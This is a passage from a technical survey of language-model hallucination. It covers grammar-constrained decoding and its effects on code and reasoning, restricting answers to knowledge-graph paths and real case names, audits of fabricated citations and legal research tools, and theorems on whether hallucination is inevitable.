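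The proof uses a model that gives every symbol the same probability at every step. For outputs of length n, the value of h for each first symbol is the fraction of its possible continuations that the grammar admits. Multiplying each value by the number of possible continuations and adding the results gives the number of strings of length n in the grammar. An algorithm that computes h could therefore be used to count these strings, which is a known #P-complete problem.

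Rejection sampling avoids the calculation but needs 1/h attempts on average, where h is its value at the start of the output. That is about nine attempts in the example above. When Nie and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write balanced brackets, h was about one in ten million.

Nie and colleagues also examined masks combined with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model accepts or replaces them by a rule that leaves the large model's distribution unchanged. With a mask, the same rule reproduces the masked distribution, not the conditioned one. They confirmed this in 33 combinations of model and grammar, where the observed frequencies were within a total variation distance of 0.007 of the masked distribution. For Qwen3-8B and brackets nested at most three deep, the masked and conditioned distributions were 0.996 apart, where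 1 would mean no overlap. The distance was 0.17 to 0.68 for small sets of permitted JSON strings.

If the decoder weights each token by h, it samples from the conditioned distribution. This is feasible when the grammar is small enough to enumerate. In a test with a toy model and 988 bracket strings, using exact values of h reduced the distance to that distribution from 0.418 to 0.014, and the remainder was sampling error. Estimating h from one token ahead took less computation but reduced the distance only to 0.359, and it made results worse on three JSON formats. Simulating eight continuations of each candidate token reduced the distance to 0.018 but took about 86 runs of the model per position.

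Estimates of h must be accurate when h is small. Nie and colleagues show that if every estimate is within δ of the true value, and the average of h over the allowed tokens is m, the distance at that step is at most δ/(m − δ). In the two-token example, m is 0.109, so each estimate must be within about 0.01 of the true value to guarantee a distance below 0.1.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, train a small model to estimate h from information the monitor already has, such as its position in the grammar. They collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and record which are admissible. Averaged across their test grammars, the correction reduced the divergence from the conditioned distribution to between a fifth and a quarter of its value under masking alone, and took at most 1.25 times as long as masking alone. An earlier method that corrects itself by repeated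 sampling took up to 20 times as long as masking. The formal guarantee still holds because the correction only reweights tokens that the mask allows.

AdapTrack, Li, Li and Li's method, returns to earlier tokens instead. It starts by assuming that h is 1 everywhere and lowers its estimate whenever it meets forbidden tokens. The further the estimate falls, the more likely the program is to go back to an earlier token and choose again. The researchers tested it on 419 functions from another library, TensorFlow, that had been given longer names in a newer version. Qwen2.5 Coder 7B gave the correct new name 7% of the time without a constraint, 18% with a mask and 55% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 examples of real code, the figures were 22%, 36% and 49%. The model had often ranked the right function highest among those that exist, but masking had kept it from choosing that function.

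### Effects on generated code

Mündler, He and colleagues tested their type monitor on six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. Using problems from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks, the models wrote TypeScript functions from descriptions, translated Python functions into TypeScript and repaired programs that didn't compile. On the writing and translation tasks, the monitor removed 75.3% of compilation errors on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. A perfect monitor for syntax alone would have removed 9.0% and 4.9%, because most of the errors involved types.

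Relative to the original rates, the share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% in writing and 5.0% in translation. It rose by 37% in repair, where the models had done poorly before. When Gemma 2 27B wrote functions, 26 programs compiled only with the monitor. Of these, 17 also passed their tests, and the other 9 were well-typed but did the wrong thing. The monitor increased the typical running time by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

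These results don't show whether gaps in the monitor could spoil programs that would have worked without it, because Mündler and colleagues applied it only to programs that had failed to compile. Li, Li and Li used a type monitor for TypeScript throughout. With greedy decoding, masking lowered the share of correct programs in five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, with the largest drop from 56.7% to 52.1%.

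A complete monitor could not have caused this, because it would never remove a token that greedy decoding picks while producing a correct program. Li, Li and Li therefore attribute the result to the monitor's limitations. AdapTrack did better than masking in all eight combinations, but worse than no constraint in two of them.

### Effects on reasoning

Many applications need answers in a fixed format such as JSON, and several studies have found that this requirement makes models worse at reasoning. The cause could be the mask or the instruction to use the format, which changes the model's predictions before the mask is applied. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated these two causes by comparing models' free answers to mathematics, science and logic problems with their answers in four formats, with and without a mask.

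For six open models, the instruction alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Adding the mask raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered the share of correct answers by another 1.6 points, from 57.3% to 55.7%. Free answers were correct 61.5% of the time.

Some of the mask's harm to performance may come from the particular grammars. The one for XML, a markup language, forbids less-than and greater-than signs inside the reasoning, which a model may well need to solve a mathematics problem. In five of the six open models, the XML mask increased the loss on mathematics. The ban can't be the whole explanation, since the JSON mask has no such ban and still lowered performance in four models.

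Three of the four commercial models in the study lost little or nothing from the instruction alone. One of them, GPT-5.4 nano, failed badly under masks for formats other than JSON and lost 59 points on mathematics with XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders that the mask allowed, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints".

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that the harm depends on how much spare capacity a model has. On 100 hard mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89% accuracy when asked for detailed JSON, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. An equally detailed request for ordinary prose lowered Haiku's accuracy only to 80.7%. Even a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, though the difference was only 7 answers out of 133.

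Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same Haiku model. The two tests differed in format as well as in the difficulty of the problems. Lee and colleagues required only a field for reasoning and one for the answer, while Fan also required the known values, the approach and a verification of each step. Fan attributes most of Haiku's loss to answers that ran out of space. The figures are therefore better evidence about the effects of long forms and short output limits than about JSON itself.

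Most of Fan's results come from instructions without a mask, but one experiment compared the modes that commercial systems offer. GPT-4o mini solved 60% of the problems in free text and 51% in a mode that only enforces correct JSON, a difference that could be due to chance. It solved 10% when it had to reply with only a function's inputs, because that format left no room to reason.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, in *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026), reply that masks have taken the blame for the effects of prompts. They prove that if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same, and the correct answer is admissible, masking cannot make the correct answer less likely:

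P(correct answer with mask) = P(correct answer without mask) / Z* ≥ P(correct answer without mask)

Z* is the product of the Z values along the correct answer, and it is at most 1.

The two-token example satisfies the theorem because masking leaves the probability of the true output at 10%, even though it raises that of the false output from 0.9% to 90%. The theorem allows this increase because its measure of accuracy treats a false answer and an unreadable one as equally bad. Masking cannot make the output worse by that measure, but it can harm a user who would notice a broken answer but believe a false one.

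The experiments supporting the reply used eleven open models. One task was to join the last letters of four names. Each model first reasoned freely. A second model then extracted the answer from that reasoning, once with a mask that required exactly four letters and once without it. Among six Qwen models, the mask raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for the smallest model's reasoning and from 86.8% to 89.9% for the largest model's. Across the experiments, rules like this, which encode something known about the answer, raised accuracy by up to 17.4%. Rules about format alone helped less consistently.

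A correct answer counted as wrong if the scoring program could not extract it, so part of the gain reflects better formatting. The theorem also doesn't apply when the mask covers the reasoning, as it did in the tests by Lee and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues accept that masking can then raise or lower accuracy. When they forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy usually rose, but one model's accuracy fell by 6.6% on competition mathematics.

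The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that the instruction harms performance more than the mask does, and both get better results when the model reasons first and formats afterwards. In Lee and colleagues' tests, answering freely and reformatting in a second step significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened them for 2. Fan's version, with both stages in one reply, recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. Using a separate second step roughly doubles the number of tokens.

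Training can also make a model less likely to break a rule. If a model is unlikely to write anything inadmissible, h is close to 1 for every token it is likely to choose, so the mask distorts little. Tuccio and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the models' own admissible outputs, rewarding those to which the original model gave high probability and from which it could reconstruct the input. Scores under greedy masked decoding rose by an average of 9.8 points on translation into written sign language, text classification and the recognition of names, with no extra computation at the time of use.

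## Answers restricted to existing records in knowledge graphs and legal research

A mask that only enforces a grammar still lets a model output invented court cases with plausible names. Restricting the model to names on a list of real cases prevents this, though the model can still choose the wrong case.

### Prefix trees of names

A program can store such a list as a prefix tree, or trie, in which each branch carries a token and each path from the root to an end point spells one item. Suppose a list holds three US Supreme Court cases, *Brown v. Board of Education*, *Brown v. Mississippi* and *Miranda v. Arizona*, and each word is one token. The tree allows "Brown" or "Miranda" as the first token. After "Brown v." it allows only "Board" or "Mississippi", and the mask removes every other token. The model must name one of the three cases, even if the question is about a fourth.

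*Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (2020) applied this method to the titles of about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Scoring every title would be slow, so the program uses beam search, which extends a few promising partial titles (for example, ten) in parallel. The titles average six tokens, and the running time does not depend on how many titles the tree holds.

*GenIE* (2021) uses the same idea to extract facts from text as triples, each made of two entities and a relation between them, such as (Accra, capital of, Ghana). It has one tree for the names of entities and another for the names of relations. With 6 million entities and 1,000 relations, the trees allow more than 10¹⁵ triples, most of them false. For example, they allow the false triple (Kumasi, capital of, Ghana) because both places and the relation are in the trees.

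### Paths in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database of triples that its makers believe to be true. A tree built from whole triples would exclude the false one about Kumasi, as long as the graph doesn't contain it. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, build trees from paths, which are chains of triples. One of their examples is a path in which Alice is married to Bob and Bob is the father of Charlie. Their system answers a question in four steps:

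1. It finds the entities that the question mentions and collects every path of one or two triples that starts from them.
2. It writes each path as a line of text, splits the line into tokens and adds it to a prefix tree.
3. A small model, trained for this task, generates ten paths under the mask. After each path the mask switches off, and the model proposes an answer.
4. A general model, such as ChatGPT, reads the paths and proposed answers and writes the final answer, also without a mask.

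Luo and colleagues call a path faithful if the graph contains it. They tested the system on two sets of questions about Freebase, a large public knowledge graph. For the questions it answered correctly, 100% of the paths were faithful. The mask guarantees that every path is faithful, even when the answer is wrong.

Every path the system generated was in the graph, but not all of its answers were correct. With ChatGPT writing the final answers, the system gave at least one correct answer to 92.6% of the questions in WebQSP, the easier set, and 72.7% in CWQ, the harder one. Precision, the share of its listed answers that were correct, was 80.0% on WebQSP and 61.1% on CWQ.

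Removing the mask reduced accuracy on WebQSP but left it almost unchanged on CWQ. Without the mask, however, only 48.1% of the correct answers on CWQ came with a path that existed in the graph. In one example, the model produced a path in which the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, then correctly answered that he was from Mobile, Alabama.

Choosing a relevant path had a much larger effect on accuracy. When Luo and colleagues used the small model without its special training, the mask still ensured that every path existed, but the system found a correct answer to only 28% of the WebQSP questions. ChatGPT found one for 59% without using a graph.

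An answer based on records is true if the records are right and the answer uses them correctly. The mask guarantees neither. Luo and colleagues assume the records are right, on the grounds that people have usually verified the facts in a knowledge graph. If Freebase gave the wrong birthplace for someone, the mask would block the right one. An answer can also draw a false conclusion from correct records. Even in their own example, Luo and colleagues infer that Alice is Charlie's mother from two triples that could both be true if she were Charlie's stepmother.

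The restriction also limits coverage. An answer three triples away from the entities in the question is not in the tree, and the tree has no path for indicating that the graph lacks the answer. The general model can still abstain or answer from memory, but the guarantee does not cover that output.

### Fabricated academic references

A citation also either matches a record or doesn't. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) measured how often models invent citations when they have no records to consult. Naser asked ten small and mid-sized commercial models for references on about 100 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. A program then looked up the 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases and found no confirmed match for 42% of them. The rate ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

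Most of the unmatched citations were distorted versions of real ones. The program scored each citation from 0 to 100 on how well its title, authors and year agreed with a record, and counted a score of at least 80 as a confirmed match. Lowering the threshold to 65 cuts the unmatched share from 42% to 17%. The lower threshold seems reasonable, because a model with web search found that 71 of 75 sampled citations with scores between the two thresholds were real. Only 6% of the unmatched citations, or 2.5% of the total, resembled no known publication.

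Prompting did little to solve the problem. Naser's instructions told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. When he asked for recent papers, 74.1% of the citations had no confirmed match, compared with 55.0% when he asked for foundational ones. (The overall rate is lower, presumably because other prompts supplied a list of real papers to choose from.)

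One type of prompt, which told the models to explain a topic without citing anything, did eliminate fabricated references. None of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that requests for citations cause the fabrication, and that models have no intrinsic tendency towards it. But the result shows only that the models followed the instruction not to cite, so they avoided fabricated references by giving no references at all.

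Filtering by agreement worked better. Of the titles that only one model cited, 16.5% matched a record, compared with 95.6% of those that at least three models cited. Asking one model the same question three times had a similar effect: 28.6% of titles that appeared once matched a record, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. Both filters also discard real papers, including the 16.5% of single-model titles that matched a record.

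Looking up each citation is a more direct test. A program can delete any citation that has no match, but it may delete real ones too, since 8 of 75 sampled citations that Naser's program had rejected were real. A lookup also cannot establish that a paper supports the claim it is cited for. Naser asked for lists of papers, so his audit measures only whether the references exist.

### The Stanford study of legal research tools

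Legal research tools have access to large databases of real cases, and their makers have advertised this as a way to prevent hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its product Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content.

Both companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds documents that seem relevant and the model receives them along with the question. Unlike a prefix tree, this method does not restrict what the model can write. LexisNexis bases its promise on checking citations against its database. The company told Legal Dive, a trade publication, that a citation without a link is one it could not validate.

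In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, the latter of which draws only on articles by the company's own lawyers. The researchers registered 202 questions in advance. Of these, 80 were general research questions (some from bar exam materials), 70 concerned law that had changed or that differed between jurisdictions, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts about cases.

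The researchers graded the answers by hand. An answer is correct if it is factually right and relevant, and a single false statement makes it incorrect. A correct answer is grounded if its main claims cite valid and applicable sources. It is ungrounded if those claims have no citations, and misgrounded if the cited source does not apply or does not support the claim. The researchers give the example of a misgrounded answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

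Under these grades, an answer is accurate if it is correct and grounded, hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded. Another grader, using only the written criteria, agreed with the original outcome for 85.4% of 48 sampled answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
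| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without access to documents. Ask Practical Law AI matched the low rate of Lexis+ AI only because it gave so many incomplete answers. Westlaw's rate was high partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Longer answers contain more claims, and one false claim is enough for an answer to count as a hallucination.

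A citation can be real and still fail to support a claim. Lexis+ AI, for example, stated that if a driver cannot produce identification, police may search the car for it without a warrant. It attributed this rule to a decision known as *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez*, a real case on the same question in which the court overruled *Arturo D.* Checking that the case exists would not reveal the error, and a lawyer would have to read the case to discover that it contradicts the claim. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. They add that if only the existence of a case mattered, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would count as free of hallucinations.

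The study also found a failure of the first condition, that the record must be right. A database can contain an exact copy of a court decision that is no longer law. Westlaw marks such cases with a red flag, and Magesh and colleagues suspect that its AI tool omits flagged cases from its citations. In one answer, the tool stated a legal rule without citing a source. The wording came from a 2003 Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. If the researchers are right, the tool dropped the citation but still stated the overruled rule, which made the error harder to detect.

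More often, the tools misused a sound record or retrieved the wrong one. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the retrieved documents were relevant. For example, Westlaw's tool presented an announcement by the defendant, the company behind the online game Second Life, as the court's ruling. Poor retrieval was the most common cause of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, contributing to 47% of them.

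### The vendors' replies and later tests

The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had denied three requests for access. In a statement quoted in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research on cases and statutes, and that AI-Assisted Research was the right tool. It then gave the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

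In a second reply, Thomson Reuters reported about 90% accuracy in its internal tests and said that the study used types of question its customers rarely or never ask. The two results may be compatible, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and do not claim that their rates apply to everyday use. But outsiders cannot check how hard the questions in the company's internal tests were.

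The companies also disputed the meaning of "hallucination". LexisNexis said that its promise was "not perfection" but that all linked citations were free of hallucinations, and that a new version of Lexis+ AI addressed many of the problems in the study. Dahn (2024), head of product management for Westlaw, argues in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* for the word "errors", because many people use "hallucination" only for fabrications. Under that narrow definition, most of the examples in the Stanford study would not count as hallucinations, since they misstate cases that exist.

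Nobody appears to have repeated the Stanford questions on the companies' newer products. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes the closest test. The evaluation company Vals AI gave about 200 research questions to three smaller legal tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers, and scored accuracy separately from the quality of the sources. The legal tools and ChatGPT both scored 80% for accuracy, and the lawyers scored 71%. For sources, the legal tools averaged 76% and ChatGPT scored 70%. Access to legal databases seems to have improved the citations without making the answers more accurate.

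Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis took part. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that LexisNexis had also withdrawn from an earlier Vals AI test, saying that an upgrade to Lexis+ AI had made the analysis out of date.

In April 2026, a federal appeals court in *U.S. v. Farris* criticised a lawyer over a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, a newer product than those in the Stanford study. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court ruled that citing real cases did not absolve the lawyer, who had failed to verify the tool's output.

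## The diagonal argument that every computable model is wrong somewhere

The methods described so far aim to rule out particular kinds of error. A more ambitious goal is a model that answers every question correctly. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that no training procedure can produce such a model for every possible set of correct answers. The proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which showed in the nineteenth century that some infinite sets are larger than others.

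### A world with one correct answer per question

Correctness is hard to define for the real world, so Xu and colleagues define a formal world in which a ground-truth function f assigns exactly one correct output f(s) to every input string s. A model is a total computable function, meaning a program that stops and gives an output for every input. It learns from examples of inputs with their correct outputs, and it has a different state after each example.

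A model hallucinates with respect to f if each of its states disagrees with f on at least one input. To avoid this, it must agree with f on every input after some finite number of examples. Any disagreement counts as an error, whether it is a false date, a correct date in another format or "I don't know".

### Building the truth from the models' answers

Suppose all answers are whole numbers. The table lists the answers of four models to four inputs, followed by two truth functions that contradict them.

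| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 1 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 2 | **8** | 0 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 | **6** |
| Truth A | 5 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Truth B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Truth A adds 1 to each number on the diagonal, so model 0 is wrong on input 0, model 1 is wrong on input 1, and so on for every model in the list, however long it is.

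Under Truth B, each model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. The correct answer for input 3 is the smallest number that none of models 0 to 3 gives. Those models answer 0, 5, 0 and 6, so the correct answer is 1. For input 4, the correct answer differs from the answers of models 0 to 4, and so on. Model 3 is therefore wrong on input 3 and every later input.

More training does not prevent the error, because each row in the full proof is one state of one model. The list starts with model 0 untrained, model 1 untrained, model 0 after one example and model 2 untrained. In this order, no state up to row k has been trained on the answer to input k, so the proof can still choose that answer.

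### What each theorem assumes

Both truth functions are computable if a program can generate the list of models. To find the truth for input k, a program runs the models up to row k and picks a number that none of them gave. Xu and colleagues argue that this condition holds for all current language models, because they run in polynomial time (at most a fixed power of the input's length) and a program can list a set of functions that contains them all.

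However, no program can list all total computable functions. If one could, Truth A would be a computable function missing from the list. For the general case, *Hallucination is Inevitable* therefore constructs a truth function for each model. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, obtain a single truth function that every computable model gets wrong somewhere. That function cannot be computable, because a program that computed it would make no errors.

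| Result | Models covered | Truth | Errors per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Theorem 1 | Any set that a program can list | One computable function for the whole set | At least one |
| Xu and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Any set that a program can list | One computable function for the whole set | Infinitely many |
| Xu and colleagues, Theorem 3 | Any single computable model | A computable function that depends on the model | Infinitely many |
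| Suzuki and colleagues, Theorem 8 | All computable models | One non-computable map | Infinitely many |

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) assumes that a program can list all computable models and concludes that every one of them is wrong somewhere about a single computable truth function. This is a contradiction, because the truth function is computable, so it would itself be on the list and would have to disagree with itself.

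A fourth theorem in *Hallucination is Inevitable* concerns orderings, such as a ranking of films. After learning every comparison among the first 2n items, a model must compare the next two. The proof constructs an ordering that places both above all the earlier items, in the reverse of the model's answer. The examples contain no information about the new pair, so nobody could do better than guess.

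### From a constructed truth to real questions

Xu and colleagues conclude that models must also hallucinate in the real world because the formal world is part of it. This step is weak because the theorems show that for each model, there is some truth function it gets wrong, whereas real facts such as the schoolteacher's birthday aren't chosen to contradict a model's answers. The same paper also proves that if a program can list all the candidate truth functions, some model can learn any of them perfectly from finitely many examples.

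No program can solve certain real problems, even though they weren't constructed to make programs fail. For example, no program can correctly decide for every computer program whether it eventually stops. A model that must answer Yes or No to every such question is therefore wrong on infinitely many of them. If it were wrong on only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would turn it into a program that is never wrong.

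*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025) raises three objections to the earlier theorems. One is that not every error is a hallucination, and that any system will make errors in a world built to contradict it. Another is that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are only finitely many, and a training set could in principle contain them all. That is correct, but such a training set would be impractically large, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs of just ten tokens.

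His remaining objection is that a question can have many acceptable answers, and that "I don't know" should not automatically count as wrong. Suzuki and colleagues address the first point by giving each question a set of acceptable answers. Their theorem still holds because they construct a ground truth in which each question has only one acceptable answer. If every set had to include "I don't know", a program that always gave that reply would never err, and the theorem would be false.

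Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They reply that if a model gives a definite answer to any question outside its training data, that answer is wrong in some formal world. This is true, but it means only that the training examples do not logically settle the question. The answer may still be right in the actual world. Xu and colleagues also exempt systems that use databases, search engines or programmed rules, because these have information about the truth beyond the training examples. The theorem for single models therefore does not apply to the legal research tools described above.

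### Infinitely many errors with a negligible probability

An infinite set of questions can be very unlikely to come up. Suppose someone asks question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many questions, but the probability that someone asks one of them is less than one in a million.

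Suzuki and colleagues prove that training can make the probability of error as small as desired, whatever the truth is. Their theorem has three main conditions: the training questions must be independent draws from the same distribution as the later questions, every training answer must be acceptable, and there must be enough data. Knowing in advance how much data is enough also requires a limit on how often long questions occur.

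The proof uses an algorithm that memorises every training question with its answer and returns an empty string for any other question. There are finitely many short questions, so a large enough random sample will include nearly all the ones people are likely to ask. The algorithm never gives a false answer, because its stored answers are all acceptable. For this algorithm, the theorem's "hallucination probability" is therefore a limit on the share of questions it leaves unanswered.

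Suppose the alphabet has 27 characters and 99.5% of questions have at most 20 characters. The formula in the proof then requires about 1.7 × 10³⁴ examples for 99% confidence that the error probability is below 1%. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of examples any algorithm needs grows exponentially with question length. They expect real models to need far fewer, because language has regularities that their theorem does not account for.

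They conclude that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. The proof supports that conclusion, since the diagonal argument puts no lower limit on how often errors occur. But it does not show that any real model has a low error rate. They also concede that whether rare errors matter depends on the application.

### The open-world objection

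Bowen Xu accepts this result for what he calls a closed world, where future questions resemble the training data. He argues that an intelligent system must work in an open world, where the future may differ from the past and the tasks are not fixed in advance. He illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which gets food at the same time every day and, until the day it is slaughtered, expects this to continue.

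He divides hallucinations into two types. False memorisation contradicts the training data, and developers can in principle correct it because the data are finite. False generalisation, which he considers inevitable, is a wrong conclusion about a case outside the data. He excludes outdated answers, such as naming Chang'an, a former capital of China, as the present one.

The argument establishes less than the word "inevitable" suggests. If the future can differ from the past, no system is guaranteed to be right, but that doesn't mean it must be wrong. A system could also avoid errors by abstaining. Xu rejects that solution because a system that answers only from memory is no better than a database. If it has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x, it should be able to work out 1 × 2. His claim therefore depends on requiring a system to answer questions beyond those it has memorized,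 and it leaves open how many questions a system can answer without errors.

Bastounis and colleagues proved a theorem in 2024 that supports a similar conclusion. As *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) summarises it, a program that always answers and treats paraphrases of a question alike must be wrong infinitely often on certain classes of problems, some of them in basic arithmetic. To avoid these errors, the program must in effect compute when to reply "I don't know".

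### What abstention can achieve

Imamura gives a precise limit on how much a system can cover while staying sound, if it may reply Yes, No or Abstain. A system is sound if none of its Yes or No answers is wrong.

The main example is a formal theory T, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. T must be consistent, have axioms that a program can list, and be strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply. A sentence is provable if T proves it, and refutable if T proves its negation. No sentence is both, because T is consistent, but some are neither. A natural goal is a program that answers Yes to every provable sentence and No to every refutable one. Any behavior is allowed on the rest.

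No program that always stops can answer Yes to every provable sentence and No to every refutable one, because the two sets of sentences are computably inseparable. This means that no program can test membership in a set that contains every provable sentence and no refutable one. The Yes answers would form such a set, and the program itself would test membership in it. Imamura takes the inseparability result from 1958 work by the logician Raymond Smullyan.

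The reason is a form of self-reference. Suppose a program F always stops. Using Gödel's methods, one can write a sentence G in the language of T that means "F does not answer Yes to G". There are two cases:

- If F answers Yes, its run is a finite calculation that T can verify. T therefore proves that F answers Yes, which refutes G. F has answered Yes to a refutable sentence.
- If F answers No or abstains, T can verify that as well, and so proves G. F has failed to answer Yes to a provable sentence.

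A sound system must therefore abstain on G, although G has a proof. The system's programmers could add G to a list of known answers, but that would create a new program with a new sentence of the same kind.

A program can settle every provable or refutable sentence if it does not always have to stop. It lists the proofs in T until it finds one of the sentence or its negation. If T neither proves nor refutes the sentence, the program searches forever. Adding a time limit makes it a sound system that abstains when time runs out. A longer limit increases its coverage but never makes it complete. Imamura shows that for some harder pairs of sets, even letting the program run forever is not enough.

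### Decidable theories and time limits

The obstacle disappears for a decidable theory, where a program can determine whether any given sentence is provable. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of whole numbers but no general multiplication, is decidable. So is the elementary theory of the real numbers, which has both operations. For these theories, a program can be sound and still answer every question the theory settles. Imamura adds that this possibility in principle does not determine whether a deployed language model will succeed.

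Xu and colleagues list Presburger arithmetic among the problems on which current models are certain to hallucinate, on the grounds that deciding it takes too long. In the worst case, deciding a sentence of length n takes at least about 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c, so adding a fixed number of characters squares this bound. A model with a polynomial time limit cannot decide every sentence, but it can abstain when it runs out of time, so a false answer is not inevitable.

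Their experiments, from December 2023 to May 2024, are also weak evidence for such a limit. The task was to list every string of a given length made of the letters a and b, and the number of strings doubles with each extra letter. GPT-4 succeeded up to length six and failed at seven, where the full answer has only 128 strings and 896 letters. Theorems about growth do not explain this failure, because an answer of that size fits easily into the text the model could handle.

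Most ordinary factual questions are even further from these limits. A program can store the answers to the 366 yes-or-no questions about the schoolteacher's birthday in a finite table. A model gets them wrong because it lacks the information, and how often that happens is a statistical question.

### Karpowicz's four properties

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proposes an impossibility theorem that does not depend on computability. He treats text generation as an auction in which parts of the model, such as its attention heads, bid to influence the answer. Each part has some private knowledge and places a value on each possible answer. An accounting rule assigns it an "information contribution", which works like a payment. His theorem states that no mechanism can have all four of these properties when the parts disagree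 about something relevant:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Each part does best by representing its own knowledge accurately |
| Semantic information conservation | The information contributions of all parts add up to zero |
| Relevant knowledge revelation | No part with relevant knowledge loses by contributing it |
| Knowledge-constrained optimality | The answer is as close to the truth as the available knowledge allows |

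One proof borrows a theorem by the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont about which payments make honesty the best strategy. Karpowicz uses a version in which each part pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. Suppose part P values answer X at 3 and Y at 0, while part Q values X at 0 and Y at 2. The mechanism chooses X because it has the higher total. Without P it would have chosen Y, so Q loses 2 because of P, and P pays 2. Q's presence doesn't change the answer, so Q pays 0. The payments add up to 2, which violates conservation. Karpowicz states that optimality forces this payment rule, but this is doubtful because a fixed adjustment to a part's payment would not change which answer wins.

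Another proof concerns models that average the probability distributions given by their parts. It scores predictions with a rule such as the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. If two parts give that token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, they score −0.105 and −2.303, which average −1.204. The averaged probability, 0.5, scores −0.693. Conservation fails again because these two results differ, but the difference means only that the combined prediction scores better than its parts do on average. The combined prediction contains no false statement and is no more confident than the two parts are on average.

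The last proof applies to transformers, the design behind current language models, which add scores before softmax instead of averaging probabilities. In one example, a tiny transformer continues "The quick brown". One attention head gives "fox" a probability of 48%, another gives it about 15%, and the model's final probability is 38%. Karpowicz argues that the heads justify only their average, about 31%, so he calls the correct word a lucky hallucination. But the proof about averages implies that 31% would also violate conservation, so conservation cannot distinguish justified confidence from excessive confidence.

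Losing one of the other properties need not produce a falsehood either. A part may misrepresent its knowledge without affecting the answer. A system that withholds relevant knowledge may abstain, and an answer that is not the best available may still be true. Karpowicz describes a model with information that two countries were discussing a trade agreement, but none about the outcome. It could reply that they were negotiating and that it doesn't know the result. He accepts that this reply is truthful and uses the model's knowledge, and objects only that users may find it unsatisfying.

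## The calibration theorems on facts seen only once

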